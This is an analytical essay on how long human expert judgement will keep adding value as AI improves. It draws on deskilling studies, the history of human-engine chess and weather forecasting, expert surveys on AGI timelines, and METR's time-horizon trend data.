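Some of the best evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some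 of the fall.

Learners may be at greater risk than experts, because they have not yet acquired the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help. On a quiz afterwards, those who used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI users did not finish significantly faster. AI users who asked for explanations tended to learn more than those who let the AI write the code.

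Neither study tested scientific judgement, but many researchers may now get less of the practice that used to teach it to them. One Anthropic employee said in June that they had not written code for about five months. At OpenAI, several teams that held sessions to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The researchers probably got their answers faster from an agent, but they lost a chance to watch an experienced colleague work out what had gone wrong.

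Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly value autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and the ability to carry out a plan. If other companies do the same and also hire fewer juniors, they will compete for experienced people while training fewer of them. Any resulting shortage may not appear for years, since someone who would have started in 2026 might not have led a project until the 2030s.

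AI could also help people learn judgement faster. A student who directs ten experiments a week sees many more results than one who spends a month programming a single experiment. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, although the company also had more computing power. Researchers probably need to predict the results in advance and investigate the failures themselves for this extra experience to improve their judgement. If an agent does both, researchers may see more results without learning much.

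A law firm that is an Anthropic customer found that its junior lawyers were learning less about drafting after AI began writing some first drafts, according to HeadTopics. The firm responded by having junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together. Laboratories could similarly have junior and senior researchers go over failed experiments together, but this would take up the time of senior researchers, who may already have more AI output than they can check.

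## How long human judgement added value in chess and weather forecasting

Experts can keep improving a machine's results after it overtakes the best of them, provided they know when to overrule it. Nobody can yet measure how long that will last in science. Chess and weather forecasting are natural places to look for an estimate, because experts in both fields have worked alongside machines for decades and kept records of the results.

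### When engines overtook the best chess players

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½–2½. Six games were too few to show who was better, and in 2002 and 2003 Kasparov and his successor Vladimir Kramnik drew three matches against programs running on ordinary computers. But the last known human victory over a leading program under normal tournament conditions was Ruslan Ponomariov's on 21 November 2005, and a year later the program Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 without losing a game. Computers therefore caught up with the best players between 1997 and 2006, depending on how much evidence one requires.

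### How long people helped the engines

In 1998, Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player could consult an engine. "Freestyle" tournaments later allowed teams and any kind of help, and eight large ones took place between 2005 and 2008. Two American amateurs who were good with chess software won the first, ahead of grandmasters. Krakowski and two colleagues offer an explanation in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (2023), which compared the same players with and without engines. They found that AI made players' traditional skills obsolete and that working well with an engine became a separate skill.

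In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen described what people contributed when they played chess with the help of engines. They could steer an engine away from unpromising lines, manage its time, and prepare traps for an opponent's program. They could also notice when two engines disagreed and have both analyse that position more deeply. Cowen expected this last contribution to survive longest, although people would have to search deeper for serious disagreements as engines improved.

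The best data on whether the teams played better than engines alone come from Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. Regan used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, to assess 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by engines alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred move. But they took slightly less than half of the top places when he ranked performances by smallest average error, which may be because many of the engines had more thinking time. Neither measure directly shows whether the teams would have beaten the engines.

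A team's success was not always due to its human members' judgement, because strong hardware also mattered. A team running Hydra, a chess supercomputer, won the second freestyle tournament, and the author of the engine Rybka came second, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

The evidence for when people stopped helping is much weaker. Cowen relied on a discussion on a forum for Rybka users. He reported that the best teams still beat engines alone in 90-minute games around 2008, but that by 2013 some forum members thought people no longer added anything at that speed. He wrote that these claims needed more systematic testing. In 2017 an engine won a freestyle tournament in which the best human-engine team came third, but that was one event. By 2024 a program was doing the job of choosing between engines, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur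 chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

The Algorithmic Bridge and *Cyborg periods*, an essay on the stages of automation, both treat the human contribution to chess as over. That is probably right for games of ordinary length, but people could have stopped adding value in almost any year from 2008 to 2017. They therefore kept helping for somewhere between two years (2006 to 2008) and 20 years (1997 to 2017) after engines matched the best players.

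Humans kept adding value for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. In 2005 the chess computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, 5½–½ at normal speed. In the same period Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, won two games and drew one against Hydra over many months, probably with help from his own chess engines.

It is disputed whether people still add value in correspondence chess. In *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, a former highly ranked player argues that they do, for instance by finding a mistake in a published opening and leading an opponent into it. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* also describes opening research as joint work, though the company sells the databases that such players use. According to a 2022 summary on Slashdot, most games end in draws because an opponent with an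 engine is nearly impossible to beat. Results can therefore no longer settle the question easily. Even if a person improves on the engine a little, more computing power might bring the same improvement.

### How forecasters correct a weather model

A numerical weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how it will change. Forecasters look for reasons to distrust the result. Stephen Jascourt, of the US National Weather Service's training division, lists several, including a starting estimate that doesn't match satellite or radar observations, physical processes the model handles badly, and known faults such as sudden bursts of rain that exist only in the model.

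Programs can make some of these corrections too. The Weather Service began using them in the late 1960s and early 1970s, as Dallavalle and Dagostaro (2004) recount in *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*. One later method keeps a running estimate of a model's error, called its bias, at each place:

new bias = 0.98 × old bias + 0.02 × latest error

The program then subtracts the bias from the next forecast. If a model is usually two degrees too warm in a certain valley, the program learns to lower the model's forecasts there by about two degrees. It can't learn to correct an error that hardly ever occurs.

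### When the forecasters' lead disappeared

*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) compared forecasters at a US government centre with several kinds of automated forecast. It rated rain forecasts by the threat score, which is the area where heavy rain was correctly forecast as a share of the total area where it was forecast, fell or both.

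| Forecast | Automated rival | Human forecasters' result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 inch of rain, first day | Two uncorrected US models, about 1993–2012 | 20–40% better |
| At least 1 inch of rain, first day | Uncorrected European model, 2008–2012 | 5–15% better |
| Maximum temperature, 3 to 7 days ahead | US model with statistical corrections, 2007–2012 | 4–5% better, though issued four hours earlier |
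| At least 1 inch of rain, first and third days | Corrected blend of several models, 2012 | No significant difference |
| Maximum temperature, 5 to 7 days ahead | Corrected average of many European model runs, 2012 | Significantly worse |

Forecasters kept their lead over uncorrected models for two decades, even as the models improved. The threat score of the main US model rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. At its long-term rate of improvement, the model would have needed another 13 years to reach the score forecasters already had, and a similar calculation for 2001 had given 14 years. The lead barely shrank because forecasters built their forecasts on the models, so a better model gave them a better starting point.

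Human forecasters' lead disappeared when they were compared with a well-corrected combination of models. Novak and colleagues concluded that their results "raise the question of whether human-generated forecast superiority has ended". They had only two years of data for these comparisons and measured only accuracy, not how well forecasters helped people act on a warning.

Forecasters added value for longest where the models' errors were large or unusual. When they changed the corrected US temperature forecast by 8°F or more, they improved it by about 15% on average, compared with about 5% for small changes. For rainfall of at least 3 inches, they clearly beat the uncorrected European model on the first day but not on the third. Even for these extreme falls, they did no better than the corrected blend. Forecasters may have kept an advantage for longer in wind, cloud cover and visibility, because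 forecasts of these were still hard to correct automatically.

Some human judgement had moved from making individual forecasts to designing the program that matched the forecasters. The centre's staff adjusted the corrected blend's settings about every six weeks, after checking its results. In September 2026, 12 years after the doubts of 2014, the Weather Prediction Center still listed forecasts by its meteorologists alongside automated ones. That alone does not show that the meteorologists still improve accuracy.

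The weather record gives a better date than chess for the end of the human lead, at least for rain and temperature, but no clear starting date. Forecasters used models throughout, so Novak and colleagues compared people working with machines against machines alone. The early automated corrections had not matched the experts, so the roughly 40 years between the first of them and 2012 are not comparable with the gap in chess.

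### Experiments with people and AI together

People do not always improve a machine's results, even when they could in principle. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. An effect size expresses the difference between two results in standard deviations.

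On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse). Part of that loss could be a statistical effect, because using the higher of two noisy scores as the baseline makes the baseline slightly too high. Results varied greatly between experiments.

On deciding tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. On creating tasks, such as writing text or making images, they did 0.19 better. That gain could be chance, since it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In research, choosing between two finished proposals is a deciding task, and writing a proposal is a creating task. If the pattern holds there, people could still help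 AI write proposals after they have stopped helping it choose between them.

The effect also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination gained 0.46 when people were better and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%, but people using the AI reached only 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, people were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

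Freestyle chess teams did much better than this pattern would predict, given that engines had already overtaken people. Their members had chosen to specialise in working with engines, and they could explore a doubtful move before playing it. Many people in the experiments were students or online workers who had little practice with the AI. An experienced scientist may be closer to the freestyle player, but only if they have learned through practice where the AI goes wrong.

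The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so none involved the AI agents of 2026. More recent studies give some reason to think people can still help. In *SciPredict*, experts' confidence in their own forecasts was a good guide to accuracy, while the models' confidence was not. Three AI reviewers of *Nature* papers made fewer than half the criticisms human reviewers made. But both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and neither measured how well people and AI did together.

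### What carries over to science

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so engines can practise against one another millions of times. Most weather forecasts can be checked within a week, which gives feedback to both forecasters and the programs that correct the models. Seeing these results regularly allowed forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center to get better at improving on the European model over five years. Scientists choosing a research question get neither kind of feedback, so they will find it harder to learn when to overrule AI.

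Without clear results, it is also harder to notice when people stop helping. Chess players disagree by several years about when this happened in chess, even though every game has a clear result.

Both histories suggest that people will add value longest in unusual cases and where they have time to think. Choosing a research programme fits that description better than deciding which of 50 routine experiments to run next. But extra time also helps AI. *TasteVal* found that Claude Opus 5.0 chose experiments more efficiently when it reasoned for longer.

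The number of years that human judgement added value in chess and weather forecasting is a poor guide to how long it will do so in science, because it depends on how fast the machines improved. Weather forecasters' lead over the main US model was equal to about 13 years of that model's progress. If the model had improved three times as fast and the forecasters had not improved with it, their lead would have lasted a little over four years.

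### Why two cases cannot give a duration

People remember chess partly because the period when humans could add value seems to have ended. Fields where people still help after decades have no end date, so they don't appear in any list of completed cases. *Cyborg periods* gives global supply chains as an example. Suppose machines matched experts in ten fields in 2000, and people went on helping for five years in one field, ten in the next, and so on up to 50. The true average is 27.5 years, but someone who counted only the completed cases in 2026 would have five fields with an average of 15 years.

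The choice of cases can also make this period look too long. Chess attracts attention because teams of humans and engines did so well for a time. Fields where people added nothing once machines caught up have no such tournaments to write about, and *Cyborg periods* accepts that some fields may skip this period entirely.

Chess and weather forecasting are weak evidence of how long human judgement will add value in choosing research questions. Even if all three durations were drawn at random from the same distribution, the third would have only a one-in-three chance of falling between the first two, because each is equally likely to be the middle one. Chess and weather forecasting were not picked at random, and choosing research questions may not resemble either of them.

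## What expert surveys say and how they are made

Forecasters study past cases such as chess, but they also survey experts, who can consider evidence that past cases lack, like how fast today's models are improving. But the main surveys ask when machines will be able to do every task, or when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. Human scientific judgement could stop adding value well before or well after either date.

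### The questions that come closest

AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-term future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Judging research is a task, so AI should be better than people at it by then. That could happen decades earlier, because the last task AI masters might be unrelated to research, such as plumbing. The survey's date is therefore a latest date for AI to match experts in scientific judgement, but people could still add value after it by catching mistakes that the AI misses.

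Some questions are about specific research tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of being able to fine-tune a language model (train it further for some purpose) on its own by 2028. Fine-tuning is execution, the part of the work that the Coder handled in *TasteVal*.

In early 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would beat them at forecasting. This is closer to the question needed here, because it specifies both a skill of judgement and a human standard. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than they were. It also argues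 that superforecasters and AI will do best together. The company has an obvious interest in that being true, but AI could overtake superforecasters without making them useless, and the institute asked only when AI would overtake them.

The AI Futures forecasters' *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compares the value of people and AI. It defines an "Automated Coder" as AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, but that definition covers only coding.

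### How three answers become one date

AI Impacts asks some respondents how many years until machines have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having reached a milestone. It asks the others how likely machines are to reach it within three periods, including 10 and 20 years. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve of probability over time.

To draw the rest of the curve, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Gamma distributions are lopsided curves with a long right tail, and two numbers determine each one. The paper chose the two numbers that minimized the squared differences between the curve and the answers.

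Suppose a respondent expects a 10% chance after 10 years, 50% after 25 and 90% after 60. One gamma curve that comes close is

probability after t years = 1 − (1 + t/15) × e^(−t/15)

This gives 14%, 50% and 91%. It also gives 38% after 20 years, which the respondent never said.

The team then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%, and most respondents may disagree with it. If three researchers give a probability of 30% by 2042 and two give 80%, the average is 50%, though three of the five think it unlikely by then. In the 2023 survey, the average probability of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 was 10%, which could mean that everyone gave it about 10%, or that one researcher in ten was certain and the rest gave it no chance.

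In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey answers and advised against reporting only the date by which the forecast probability reaches 50%. He recommended showing the range covered by the middle half of responses and giving two points on the combined curve. After pooling the answers about tasks with those about occupations, he put the chance that full automation would be feasible at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

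### Why the wording moves the date by decades

AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, from answers given in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years earlier than in 2023. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098.

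| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap makes little sense if people take both questions literally. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Different respondents answer the two versions, so the group's answers conflict without anyone having to contradict themselves.

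*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes the later date to full automation of labour requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have had this in mind, but the survey asks when occupations could be automated, not when employers would automate them. The survey team does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks differences in definitions and wording account for part of it.

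One possible reason is that the two words bring different work to mind. "Task" suggests something with clear instructions and a clear end, like an item on a benchmark. An occupation also includes noticing that the instructions are wrong or that the project should stop. People who get the occupation version also consider several particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, before considering all jobs at once, which may remind them how much those jobs involve. If so, they may take more of scientific judgement into account, and the date of 2042 may partly reflect respondents forgetting about it. Alternatively, people may push the date for occupations back only because they find it hard to imagine a whole profession disappearing.

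The forecast dates have also moved both earlier and later over time. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. That is close to the latest AI Impacts date, but the earlier survey's definition was much easier to meet because machines only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

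In 2019, another team asked new researchers when they expected human-level machine intelligence, defined as doing almost all economically relevant tasks, and their answers gave a date of 2060. The team also asked people who had answered in 2016 again, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their combined date had moved back 14 years, from 2062 to 2076. In the AI Impacts surveys, almost all of the move towards earlier dates came after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

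### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has put new questions to the same panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), at regular intervals since the summer of 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered that round: 63 computer scientists (23%), 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also took part.

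Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- **Performance:** in every mainly non-physical occupation, it does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- **Cost:** running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

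The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The assumption makes the dates look earlier than they are. Someone who held all the median expert's views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (an 80% chance that the assumption holds × a 50% chance of AGI if it does). They would give it even odds by around 2057, when the conditional probability would reach 62.5% if it rose steadily between 2050 and 2065.

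The human advantage in scientific judgement could end before or after the AGI date. An AI could meet this definition of AGI and still judge research worse than people do, because it can fall short on 10% of the tasks in each occupation, and for scientists those might include choosing questions. It could also beat the 90th percentile but do worse than the best scientists. However, an AI might judge research better than anyone long before it can do the work of every lawyer, accountant and film editor.

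Comparing the two surveys shows how much forecasts depend on who answers and how the question is worded. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work and allows no exceptions, so it is harder to achieve than this version of AGI and should come later. Yet AI Impacts' respondents expected it by 2042, while the institute's experts, who answered 16 months later and had seen much stronger models, expected AGI in 2050.

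### How far the experts disagree

The range from 2039 to 2065 shows the typical expert's own uncertainty, not how much the experts disagree. Across all the questions in the first rounds, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation came from each expert's uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the AGI answers divide in the same way and roughly follow a bell curve, combining everyone's forecasts would widen the 26-year range by a factor of √2, to about 37 years.

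A poll from October 2026 shows disagreement more directly, though its sample was small. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI, using a definition of AGI that is easier to meet: a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. More than half (52.4%) thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, so some of those who thought AGI already existed or was at most five years away must have thought the breakthrough had already happened or would come soon.

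The same researchers disagreed about whether AI can improve itself with little human help. About 26% thought it already could, 21% expected this within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. Of the questions in these polls, this one probably comes closest to covering the future of judgement in AI research, because an AI that improves itself must decide what to try. But it doesn't cover whether a person could help the AI decide better.

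### Surveys about AI research

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports on a round of questions that the Forecasting Research Institute asked in November and December 2025. The questions covered a programming benchmark, hiring at technology companies, company values and data centres. These are signs of how fast AI research might speed up and how many people it might need, but they don't show who will choose the experiments.

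An earlier pilot went further. METR and the institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about several imagined situations, as METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes. One question was whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects. (This is presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts' was already higher.)

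A month-long project takes a good deal of judgement, so the assumption in that question is close to parity with experts. Even on that assumption, the forecasters thought a threefold acceleration unlikely. They may have expected limited computing power or slow experiments to hold research back, in which case AI could match human judgement without speeding up research much. There were only 18 forecasters, so one or two different answers could have moved the medians noticeably.

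Interviews can reveal the reasons behind a forecast, which a numerical survey answer leaves out. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would progress from assisting people to developing AI on its own, but disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

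### Who answers, and when

That difference of opinion matters because the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents the leading companies. It invited people who had published at five AI conferences or in one journal in 2023, and the companies have been publishing less and less there. Including more of their staff would probably have made the forecast dates earlier, but it might not have made them more accurate. Company researchers see unreleased models, but their careers and the value of their shares depend on rapid progress.

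Most of the people AI Impacts invites to its surveys do not reply. For the December 2024 survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was 10%, down from 15% in 2023. The researcher who leads the surveys summarised the 2023 survey in Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. One reader of the summary objected that people who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey.

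The 2023 team found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes some kinds of bias less likely, but within each group, those who expect rapid progress could still have been more likely to reply. If they were one and a half times as likely to reply as other researchers, they would make up 60% of respondents even if the profession were evenly divided.

Hardly any of the people in these surveys are chemists or biologists, who would know best what judgement in their own field involves. Mathematicians have begun to survey one another. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) came out of a September 2026 survey of graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The survey's organisers call it an informal temperature check and warn that their own opinions may have influenced the questions.

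AI Impacts published its 2042 date 21 months after collecting the answers. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models in December 2024, soon stopped producing useful ideas in *TasteVal*, where Claude Opus 5.5 later beat the best expert attempts. These results show that the survey answers predate a great deal of progress. The move from 2047 to 2042 within about a year suggests that many respondents would now give an earlier date, though the *TasteVal* results don't show this themselves.

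People who answer repeatedly may also change their minds less than the news would suggest. The institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 8 means the technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

### Forecasts that AI overtook

Experts have often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts on the subject gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that September. Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

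In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, according to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's report, the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while earlier models had solved one each, or three different problems in total, so the progress expected over five years amounted to a few extra problems.

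A bigger surprise came in mathematics in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each. In the summer of 2025, the institute had asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, which would imply only about a 5% chance by November 2026 if the probability were spread evenly over the years.

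It is too early to judge expert forecasts of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete at a stated success rate. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Less than three weeks later, METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. Experts gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028.

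These misses all point the same way, but someone who underestimates the general pace of AI will underestimate progress on every question, so five such misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than five unrelated ones would be. The experts also expected much slower progress than some company leaders do. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The experts' misses on benchmarks don't show that he is right, because building a successor takes much more than a high benchmark score.

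Summaries can also misstate what experts forecast. The institute revised its first report on the panel after readers found that it had misdescribed one question, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The question asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios as the closest to reality, which isn't the same as the scenario's probability. If everyone is sure that 20% of the panel will choose rapid progress, nobody expects a majority to choose it.

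### Why a missed benchmark need not mean a missed job loss

A forecast about human roles combines a guess about when AI will reach a certain ability with a guess about how long people will keep the work after that. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 expected AI to match experts on some test in 2030 and replace them in 2035. If AI matches them in 2026 but they keep the work until 2041, the forecast was four years too late about the test and six years too early about the job. Radiology has roughly followed this pattern so far, with demand for radiologists reaching a record years after AI beat them on some benchmarks.

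Scientific judgement could follow the same pattern, because benchmarks measure work that can be scored, and much of judgement is deciding what to do when there is no way to score the options. But the second guess could also be wrong in the other direction, if laboratories stop consulting scientists who still make better choices than the AI.

The institute's experts seem to have treated benchmarks and jobs as separate matters. In the same survey, they expected slow progress on hard programming problems and little recovery in junior hiring. People with at most a year of experience made up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023, and the median expert expected the share to be only 7.8% in 2040. Some respondents blamed AI, while others pointed to the wider economy. The experts forecast a lasting shortage of junior jobs without foreseeing the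 progress in AI that followed, so it is unclear how much that progress should change their forecast.

They also gave even odds that by the end of 2032 at least three companies worth $10 billion or more would each have no more than five full-time employees. Such a company might still depend heavily on the judgement of its few employees.

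## Extrapolating capability trends

Forecasters can also calculate a date from a trend instead of asking people for one. If a measure of AI capability doubles at a steady rate, then

time to a threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. A threshold eight times the present value is three doublings away, which takes a year if each doubling takes four months.

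Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks, if the trend holds. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage software tasks that take people 12 hours. Two working weeks, or 80 hours, is 6.7 times as long, or 2.7 doublings. At Anthropic's doubling time of roughly four months, AI systems would reach two-week tasks in 11 months, in early 2027. At the older doubling time of seven months, they would take 19 months, until autumn 2027. Anthropic's claim would therefore hold even at the much slower rate.

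Forecasts about scientific judgement are less reliable because people disagree about all three inputs: how fast AI is improving, how good it is now, and what score would mean that human judgement no longer helps.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizons. METR gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also pays skilled people to do most of these tasks, and measures the length of each by the average time of those who succeed. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

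A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually work several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and the chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

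METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Time from 12 to 80 hours at the new rate |
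|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 18 months |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 12 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 8 months |

(METR did not retest the oldest models, so the 2019 trend uses their old scores in both columns.)

METR's new tasks made recent progress look faster because they lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, so the January figures are not final.

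A change in one model's score can create or remove an apparent slowdown. Anthropic's examples are Claude Opus 3 at four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 at an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 at 12 hours a year after that. These scores imply a doubling time of 2.7 months in the first year and four months in the second. But METR's January table lists Sonnet 3.7 at 60 minutes, which would make the doubling times 3.1 and 3.3 months.

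Doubling times are still more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the time each task takes humans as exact, although the figure may come from only a few people. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for that uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if they double every 89 days, an error that large shifts a forecast by only three and a half months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time itself.

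Later doublings may also be harder. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the same 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models had horizons of a few minutes in early 2024, so a trend that starts then includes the easier stretch, and its doubling time of 89 days may be too short for tasks that take days or weeks.

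### Why measurements above 16 hours are unreliable

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs the model to fail enough tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those and used estimates for the rest.

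Suppose all 31 long tasks took 12 hours and a model completed 22 of them. If its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, roughly the ratio for Mythos Preview, the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 34 hours. If the model completed two more tasks, its 50% horizon would rise to about 50 hours. METR had no tasks in that range to check either estimate.

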